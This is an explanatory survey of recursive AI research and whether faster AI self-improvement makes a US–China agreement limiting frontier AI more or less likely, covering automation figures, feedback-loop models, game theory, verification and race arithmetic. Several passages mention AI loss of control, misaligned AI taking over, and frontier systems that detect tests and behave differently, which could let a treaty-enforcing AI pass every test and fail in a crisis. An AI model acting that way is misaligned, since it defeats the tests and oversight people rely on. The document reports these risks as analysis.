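# Recursive AI research and the prospects of an international AI agreement

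## What recursive AI research is and what a deal would cover

Recursive AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then help build their successors. By 2026 the leading AI companies had handed much of their own development work to AI, and many researchers expect the practice to speed up progress, perhaps sharply. A government that expects rapid progress may fear the technology enough to seek an agreement with its rivals to limit it, or it may race to build the most powerful systems first. Analysts disagree about which response is more likely, especially from the United States and China. Some think other factors, such as domestic politics, will matter more than the speed of progress.

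### Origins and terms

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument assumes this step can repeat, with one system creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better at AI research than the last.

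Good's idea includes automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI development, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing directions. It also includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better successors, which do the same in turn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement strictly. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) requires a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Ord uses the term far more loosely, even for cases where people still do almost all the work. The difference would matter to anyone drafting a treaty, because a ban based on Ord's definition would outlaw the daily practice of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while one based on Anthropic's would not yet affect anyone.

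This could lead to an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. AI systems could also take over most research work without causing an explosion, if the gains peter out.

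### How far automation has gone

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) more directly measures the share of research and development that AI carries out. Chan and colleagues report that the proportion of work AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. The scale used to classify the work comes from Epoch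 AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story published by KSL in September 2026.

OpenAI gives a similar account in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

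The work left to humans is mostly deciding what to try next, and the evidence on how well models can do this is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked various Claude models to propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated the best model's proposal above the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On another set of moments, where the researchers had chosen well, the models' proposals were rated better only about 20% of the time.

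These figures all come from the companies themselves, and most measure activity rather than the speed of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, provides an outside estimate of that speed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's central finding is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the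 evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot redo the work. Even if the central figure is right, a doubling of pace is well short of an intelligence explosion, though it suggests that the first part of the mechanism is already running.

### The feedback loop

In Chan and colleagues' account of that mechanism, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. They focus on software (algorithms, data, code and training methods) because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

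The workforce could be very large. OpenAI alone has enough compute (the hardware and operations used to develop and run AI) to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. A model produces about 500,000 of them on a research task of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's compute could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, and the calculation assumes that AI systems of expert ability would need about as much compute to run as today's systems.

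Earlier technologies had loops of this kind too. For example, better chips run better chip-design software, which engineers use to design the next chips. AI may differ because it can do a larger share of the work of building its successor, and that share grows as automation proceeds.

Four factors work against acceleration. The first is diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy ideas first and additional researchers duplicate one another's work. The second is limited compute for experiments and limited data for training. Limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do. The third is that some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. Anthropic has seen a mild form of this, with human code review becoming a bottleneck once Claude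 was writing so much of the code. The fourth is that some processes take time. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and Ord shows that growth cannot approach a vertical line, however large each improvement is, unless the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero.

Researchers use one quantity, the returns to research effort (r), to describe whether a growing workforce outweighs diminishing returns. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. After full automation, better software itself supplies the additional effort. If r is below 1, each round of improvement yields less than the last and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress holds steady, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

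The underlying model is short. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues assume that software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ expresses how much additional labour adds and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, because better software lets the same hardware run either more automated researchers or more capable ones. Substituting this gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as software improves whenever λ exceeds β, and r is the ratio λ/β.

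Ho and Whitfill (2025) used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The average values are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. At that rate of acceleration, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

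This calculation starts from full automation, which no company has reached, and leaves out shortages of compute and data. The estimates of r are also imprecise. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1 (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71), so the same data are compatible with progress that slows. The data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the apparent improvement in software may be due to more hardware, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Some analysts doubt that an explosion will happen. For a government, the tenfold figure is best read as a serious possibility whose timing depends on when full automation arrives.

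### What governments could agree on

A deal, in the strict sense, is an agreement between governments that limits or paces frontier AI development. Governments could also take weaker steps, and the possibilities form a ladder:

- A crisis channel lets officials reach each other quickly when an AI system causes harm or seems about to. It restricts nobody's research.
- Incident reporting commits each side to tell the other when something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues recommend it as a confidence-building measure, along with norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion.
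- Shared red lines rule out particular acts, such as certain ways of letting AI systems build their successors.
- Pacing rules leave development going but govern its speed. Ord mentions caps on the increase in capability per month and enforced pauses at set levels of capability, as rules that laws or companies might adopt; a treaty could contain the same ones.
- A verified slowdown or halt stops or slows frontier development in every participating country, with some means for each party to check on the others.

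Companies have begun to discuss a private version of the pacing rules. Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that each developer adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system. Any treaty that paces AI progress would face the same difficulty in choosing what to measure.

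A pause, the most demanding kind of deal, would require much more. In Anthropic's view, a meaningful pause needs well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped. The parties also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continues in secret could take the lead.

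Whether faster AI research makes an agreement more likely may therefore depend on the type of agreement. Fear of an accident could make both sides want a crisis channel, which would require almost no concessions from either. But faster progress also increases what each side would give up by halting its research.

### The problem of coordination

Political scientists and economists use the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to describe how such agreements fail. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. Good intentions and accurate information do not help much, because even a side that is sure of the other's restraint still gains by racing. The prospects are better in a stag hunt, where reassurance can be enough. Each side prefers restraint if, and only if, it expects the other to hold back, like hunters who can catch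 a stag together but will settle for a hare if they think their companions are about to leave.

In a commitment problem, a bargain fails because a side that grows stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep the bargain. A state might sincerely promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, but its rival might still refuse, knowing that nobody could make the winner keep its promise after an intelligence explosion.

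Writers on AI raised these worries well before the technology made them urgent. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discussed a dispute between authors who wanted regulation to slow AI development and others who replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong developed the comparison with nuclear weapons in full and were the first to state the puzzle clearly.

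Shulman and Armstrong saw two reasons why states should want an agreement on AI more than they wanted one on nuclear weapons. First, AI could give the leading state a larger advantage. The first five nuclear powers tested their first weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States did not use its four-year monopoly to prevent others from getting the bomb. In an intelligence explosion, a much shorter lead could be enough to make an advantage permanent. If the leader's research runs at ten times today's pace, a rival three months behind is behind by thirty months of progress at today's rate. Shulman and Armstrong thought that a gap of many technological generations might let the leading power safely disarm even nuclear-armed rivals. Second, merely developing such an AI system could lead to an accident that is catastrophic for everyone, including states that had stayed out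 of the race, whereas a nuclear arsenal threatens others mainly through its use.

The same features make an agreement harder to reach and to keep. AI has enormous civilian value, so restraint means giving up more than a weapon. Nuclear programmes need rare materials and large specialised equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong thought in 2011 that AI research could proceed with only skilled people and computers, and that checking on it would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring". Frontier development has since become a vast industrial undertaking, which gives inspectors more to find. Shulman and Armstrong saw enforcement as the worst problem. Other states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any sanction.

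Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. Faster AI research increases the gain from control because it makes an uncontrolled race more dangerous. It also makes coordination harder because a secret head start becomes more valuable.

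## The case that faster self-improvement makes a deal more likely

Writers who expect faster AI research to bring governments together put more weight on the gains from controlling AI than on the difficulty of coordinating. Their case has five steps, though no single author sets out all of them. First, the danger becomes hard to dismiss as AI takes over AI research. Second, that danger threatens the winner of a race as well as the loser. Third, neither the United States nor China can be sure of winning. Fourth, the benefits of advanced AI are large enough that both countries would do well by sharing them. Fifth, AI itself can help states negotiate, verify and enforce an agreement. Some of these steps would hold even if progress were slow, so they support a deal without showing that speed makes one more likely.

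### Making the danger visible

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is still a theoretical possibility. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. Automated AI research could supply that evidence if officials watched AI take over the work of the leading companies, or if an AI system caused harm that nobody intended.

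Incidents with AI systems are a second, more vivid kind of evidence. Before a US–China dialogue on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued that accelerating development and recent incidents with rogue AI had made talks about loss of control urgent. It saw signs of an opening, though it told readers not to expect a treaty. Warning incidents are useful partly because, if a developer loses control of its own system, a rival government can raise the subject without accusing anyone.

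The harm could also cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research institute, expects Chinese models to soon pose risks comparable to those of American ones, and notes that people could misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause a catastrophe anywhere. By its account, the two governments agreed on little about what the danger was when they held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, and the talks made no meaningful progress.

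*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the parties to a future treaty would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. It gives two reasons. Leading AI figures from both countries have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and any state willing to negotiate limits would probably share their view. But their signatures do not show what presidents believe, and the second reason assumes that states are already willing to negotiate, when a warning is supposed to create that willingness.

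Even strong evidence might arrive too gradually to change minds. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people won't agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Speed also helps, because automation on the scale that Anthropic reported over five months of 2026 is harder to overlook than the same change spread over a decade.

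A more serious objection is that evidence of an AI system's danger is also evidence of its power. A system that breaks into a secure network without permission is out of control, but it would also make a good weapon. Rendall and his co-authors point out that official disbelief currently lowers the risk of a preventive war, and that a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in its rival's AI. Leaders may also relax if the first powerful systems behave well, much as decades without nuclear war have made governments complacent about deterrence. Whether a warning leads to talks or to a larger military programme therefore depends on what leaders think would happen if they won the AI race.

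### Danger to the winner

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as skilled humans across all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to acquire AGI would defeat its own purpose, using only assumptions that advocates of the race already need. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival. The advantage also has to arrive suddenly, because if AI improved a country's forces gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene before that country pulled ahead.

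Under these assumptions, the leader risks provoking a war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope that the conflict stays limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the leader might avoid this, none of them convincing:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the leader would have no reason to race either.
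- It might hide the project. But rivals can monitor energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.
- Its rivals might hold back because they still expected to win. That would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

Better security does not remove the problem, because rivals that can no longer keep pace by using spies to copy the leader's work have more reason to attack. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the runners-up in a race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

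A leading state that avoids war could still lose control of its own AI. It would probably need an extremely rapid rise in capability to overpower every rival, including those with AI only slightly weaker than its own, and automated AI research might produce such a rise. The same speed would leave little time to develop ways of controlling each new system, and methods that worked on one generation might fail on a much stronger one. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, but claim that it is more likely, and far more damaging, if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage than if it does not.

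Finally, a democracy could win the race and keep control of its AI but still stop being a democracy. The company, official or agency controlling the AI would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the country had over foreign rivals, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Racing adds to this risk because it requires speed and secrecy. The risk should matter a great deal to legislators and voters, but it may not deter a leader who expects to be in charge.

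Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and not a prisoner's dilemma.

Rendall and his co-authors also describe a case in which a rational state builds superintelligence anyway. Suppose the United States believes that building it carries a 10% chance of a fatal loss of control, while abstaining leaves a 20% chance that China builds it. A government that regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. The Cold War attitude "Better dead than Red" followed the same logic, and they quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. If an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%, say, the same government would do better to hold back. So a shared danger can make a deal valuable to both states,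 but both may keep racing until they reach one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion while relying less on any one danger. They grant race advocates four claims: AGI is feasible soon, it would provide a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets it, and some rival is racing or probably will. But they list five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not act as its developers intend, could take over. People in control of obedient AI could misuse it. A state could start a preventive war. Disruptions could build up until society collapsed. Competition could also lead people to gradually hand over power to AI. Better technical alignment removes only the first of these dangers, so a state cannot make victory safe just by building AI that obeys it.

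Racing would also leave less time to deal with all five. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Legislatures and public debate cannot simply double their pace. This argument, too, depends on speed, because slower development would give safety research and politics more time to keep up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next question whether winning an AI race would benefit a state as much as advocates of racing suppose. A state might need to be many generations ahead before it could dominate its rivals, and those rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might create such a lead, but it would also raise the risk that no human government remained in control of the leading systems. These doubts weaken the case for racing, but they also weaken the case for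 a deal that requires large sacrifices, because a state that can survive in second place has less to fear from a rival's success.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on governments that put survival first, understand the stakes, and recognise that their rivals do too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's depends on governments that weigh the expected costs and benefits to their own country and take several separate risks seriously. Neither paper shows that actual governments meet its conditions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly leave aside how likely states are to cooperate on the scale required. They also take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

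They consider such certainty unrealistic. In 2025 governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took these as signs that no real race had begun. In October 2026 Rendall and his co-authors still found no clear public evidence that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States could keep a race from starting by holding back, but it could provoke China into competing if it sprinted ahead.

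Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want states to agree on mandatory safety tests, on monitoring for dangerous capabilities and, if the risks look too high, on not building AGI. They also propose joint safety research, which may be the easiest form of cooperation because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But sharing safety methods is not a deal in the strict sense, because neither side has to slow down.

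### Insurance against losing

A state that might lose the race has a reason to make a deal before the race is decided. Forethought describes the present as a veil of ignorance, in which the parties choose rules before they know who will benefit from them. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. Forethought thinks both should want this because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything.

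The average outcome is the same in both cases, so the argument depends on aversion to risk. Let u(x) be the value a state places on a share x of the world's power and resources, with u(0) = 0. The guarantee is better whenever

u(0.2) > 0.2 × u(1)

This holds for any state that values its first share, which keeps it alive and independent, more than each further share of the same size. The exception is a state that wants supremacy for its own sake. The favourite in the race can reason the same way, because a certain 80% of a very large total is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

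However, the United States and China are not equally uncertain about which of them would come out ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead that would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. If the American government expected this, it might see little need for an agreement as insurance. But it could not rule out theft, sabotage or the loss of its own systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels; the fifth is enough to withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

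Forethought accepts that the opportunity is temporary, because once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share. Faster AI research therefore gives states a stronger reason to insure themselves but less time to do so.

### Sharing the gains

Insurance is easier to agree on when there is plenty to divide. Forethought expects a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and robotic labour to raise them much further. If leaders understood this, they might care less about winning a slightly larger share and more about avoiding a catastrophe that destroyed the whole. Rendall et al., citing the technologist Eric Drexler, suggest that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict.

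Rising wealth might encourage caution too. Richer societies tend to spend more on safety, and people with more to lose will usually pay more to avoid losing it. But this effect takes time. Forethought hopes that societies will capture much of the wealth from advanced AI before the technology becomes catastrophically dangerous, and a very fast intelligence explosion would leave them less time to do so.

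In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to Plan A, a proposed US–China slowdown, on the grounds that power is harder to share than income. Both countries can become ten times richer, but they cannot both become stronger than each other. The plan would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. These terms might persuade Beijing to sign, but Friedman thinks they are also the most likely to make Washington refuse. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Even if they face a common danger, the two governments would still have to agree on who should keep the lead, who may inspect sites linked to the military, and how to divide the gains.

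Forethought would reply that even the leader should prefer a secure majority to a gamble on getting everything. That answers a government concerned mainly with prosperity, but one concerned with security will also ask what its rival might later do with the remaining 20%, and whether either side could be held to its promises. The case for a deal therefore depends heavily on whether AI can make promises easier to trust.

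### How AI could help states bargain

States sometimes miss mutually beneficial agreements because nobody finds the terms, negotiation is too slow and costly, or the parties will not reveal what they know. Forethought suggests that AI diplomats could search through far more possible terms than human delegations can. They could also handle secrets in a way people cannot, because a developer can make an AI system forget them.

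Each government could privately tell its own AI delegate the least it would accept and which sites it most wants to protect. The two delegates would then negotiate using this information, report only the agreed terms, and forget everything else. A human negotiator who learned the same secrets would still know them afterwards. The terms themselves would give some clue to what each side was willing to accept, and both governments would have to trust the computers on which the delegates ran.

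There is little evidence that AI can do this between hostile states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Tessler and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2024, as evidence that language models can improve political deliberation. Forethought mentions an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in various conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. These results suggest that AI can help people find common ground and correct false beliefs, but the participants were not governments with their survival at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite contrary evidence, a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in language models. Today's models are much more capable than those in these studies, so the results are weak evidence of how a current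 model would negotiate.

### How AI could help states inspect

Arms control often fails because inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance without seeing so much that they threaten the other side's security. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and Katzke and Futerman apply it to AI. The tradeoff is mildest when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. States could further reduce the security risk from inspections by keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

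Recursive AI research weakens this reasoning. A company can use the same models and chips to serve customers and to run automated researchers, so an inspector may find it hard to tell the two uses apart. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the scale of the training required, and automated researchers are meant to produce better algorithms.

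An AI inspector could help with the first problem. It might read a data centre's records, decide whether the work broke the rules, report only yes or no, and then retain nothing it had read. Forethought suggests more generally that privacy-preserving surveillance could let states verify agreements that they cannot verify now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes, however, that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

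Katzke and Futerman reply that inspection need not be close to perfect. In a stag hunt, a state holds back as long as it is confident enough that its rival is doing the same, and it needs less confidence the more it prefers mutual restraint to a race. This is correct, but the required confidence also rises with how much a state would lose by holding back alone, and under their own assumption of a decisive advantage, that loss is enormous.

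### How AI could make promises binding

The most ambitious proposal, from Forethought, addresses the commitment problem. Two countries with automated armed forces would build the terms of a treaty into those forces and let each other verify this. They could instead hand enforcement to a "treaty bot", an AI system that belongs to neither side and would carry out the agreed terms. A state that won the race could then not simply go back on the treaty, because its own army would not obey an order to break it.

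Katzke and Futerman are much less hopeful about binding promises. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake, so they rely on inspection instead. The disagreement depends on whether one country can verify what another country's AI will do, which is hard even for the AI's developers. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do, so a treaty bot that passed every test might still fail in a crisis.

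Binding promises can also do harm. A state could use the same technology to commit itself irrevocably to retaliation, or to make blackmail more credible. And a treaty that nobody can break could stay in force after both sides had come to regret its terms.

### Whether the tools would come in time

AI good enough to negotiate and enforce a treaty may arrive only alongside the systems the treaty is supposed to limit. *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion*, a short and openly speculative forum post, suggests that AI might greatly improve human coordination before it sets off an intelligence explosion. One commenter replied that coordination problems would probably be the last thing AI solved, if it solved them at all.

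Even if the tools come first, governments may be slow to use them. Forethought notes that treaties can take years to negotiate and that superintelligence might not speed this up dramatically. On Chan and colleagues' figures, an intelligence explosion could be well advanced by the time negotiations ended. In early 2025, when AI companies were already using their own models to write code, American and British officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available ones. Leaders also tend to choose advisers for their loyalty, and may treat AI advice the same way. Forethought therefore recommends building the tools, training officials and settling the main terms before an intelligence explosion begins.

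Preparation helps less with the problem of trust. China and the United States would each have good reason to distrust an AI mediator built in the other country. The better AI becomes at persuasion, the more each government must worry that the other's system will talk its negotiators into a bad deal. If each side brings its own AI delegate, neither has to rely on the other's, but they still need a shared place to negotiate and a common way to confirm that the delegates have forgotten what they learned.

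An early agreement could avoid some of this by relying on older methods. Satellites can spot large data centres, and employees can report violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty, supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so that neither country has to take the other's word. Katzke and Futerman expect that even limited checks could create some initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other comply. These methods suit a limit on very large training projects. They would be much less useful against automated researchers running on ordinary commercial hardware, where the two governments would need AI inspectors they both trusted.

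## The case that it makes a deal less likely

Other writers agree that AI may soon improve very quickly, and most agree that this would be dangerous, but they think this forecast makes a deal less likely because a government that believes it will try harder to be first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because leaders who took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up.

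### How a short lead becomes a long one

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the widening gap that Shulman and Armstrong described could open up. Suppose the leading country's pace of AI progress rises exponentially to ten times today's over 18 months, which is close to what Chan and colleagues' figures imply for the period after full automation. Its rival follows exactly the same path six months later. If t is the number of months since the leader began to accelerate, the leader's pace, as a multiple of today's, is

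10^(t/18)

Adding up this pace over time gives the leader's total progress, in months of progress at today's pace:

P(t) = (18 / ln 10) × (10^(t/18) − 1) ≈ 7.82 × (10^(t/18) − 1)

After 18 months the leader has made 7.82 × 9, or about 70, months of progress. The rival is where the leader was at month 12, with about 28 months of progress. The gap has therefore grown from six months to about 42.

| Months since the leader began to accelerate | Leader's pace (today = 1) | Leader's progress | Gap to the rival |
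|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 28 | 19 |
| 18 | 10 | 70 | 42 |

The gap always equals the leader's progress over the previous six months, so it grows as the leader speeds up. On the same curve, a lead of three months would grow to about 25.

The curve is a simplification. In Chan and colleagues' model, progress speeds up slowly at first and then more steeply than an exponential. If progress followed that shape and still reached ten times today's pace at month 18, the gap at that point would be about 28 months. A shortage of compute could slow both countries, and a rival with fewer chips might accelerate less than the leader. Theft could shorten the lead. The gap would also shrink back to six months if both countries eventually returned to today's pace, so the leader would have limited time to turn its lead into a permanent advantage.

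### Why the prize grows

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

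The calculation above does not produce a lead that large. A six-month lead would be worth 20 years of progress only if the leader averaged 40 times today's pace over those six months. The comparison is loose because AI now improves much faster than tanks or missiles do, and nobody knows how quickly better AI would produce better weapons. Some analysts also doubt that any lead would let a country disarm a nuclear power. But even a modest chance that the lead would be decisive makes coming first more valuable and coming second more harmful.

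Fear of a catastrophe may do little to offset this. Suppose a state believes that somebody will soon build superintelligence whatever it does. Let b be the prize for coming first, l the loss from falling behind, and d the expected damage from a catastrophe that would hit everyone. Coming first is worth b − d and coming second is worth −l − d, so the advantage of coming first is

(b − d) − (−l − d) = b + l

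*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players choosing when to deploy AGI. It finds a "suicide region" in which players deploy early even though the expected outcome is negative once they count the risk, because waiting is worth so little in a winner-take-all contest.

The cancellation works only if d is the same whatever the state does. If one state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, perhaps because its rival then feels able to slow down, the damage no longer cancels out. Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint depends on restraint having this effect. Within the model itself, the suicide region disappears if the winner has to share enough of the prize.

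*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

U = m₁ − ψm₂, with ψ > 0

A state that pauses alone loses security immediately, whereas the harm from misaligned AI lies in the future. Faster AI research increases the immediate loss. At ten times today's pace, each month of pausing gives up what would now be ten months of progress. But this calculation leaves out catastrophe. It describes a government that cares only about relative capability, and does not show that actual governments think this way.

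### Why the two sides would want different limits

Negotiators would also have to decide what happens to the gap. If both countries stop where they are, the one behind stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts, though without an agreement it would have reached the leader's present level in six months. If both may instead advance to a common ceiling at the leader's present level, the one behind catches up in six months and the leader loses its whole advantage. In the example, the gap grows from six months of progress at the start to 42 months by month 18, so longer talks give the two sides more to argue about.

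In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) expects China to refuse a pause. He argues that the American lead depends mainly on better access to compute, that China is determined to close the gap, and that its interest in safeguards is largely a way to blunt the American advantage. Goldstein infers this from China's position and quotes no Chinese official who objects to a freeze.

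A freeze would interrupt work that Chinese developers already have under way. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Major policymakers were in the audience, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026).

The leading country may be just as reluctant. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes Ted Greenwood's 1986 judgement that no arms control agreement had ever held back a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. Greenwood later considered the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles more significant, but noted that it stopped one use of a known technology, not the development of new ones.

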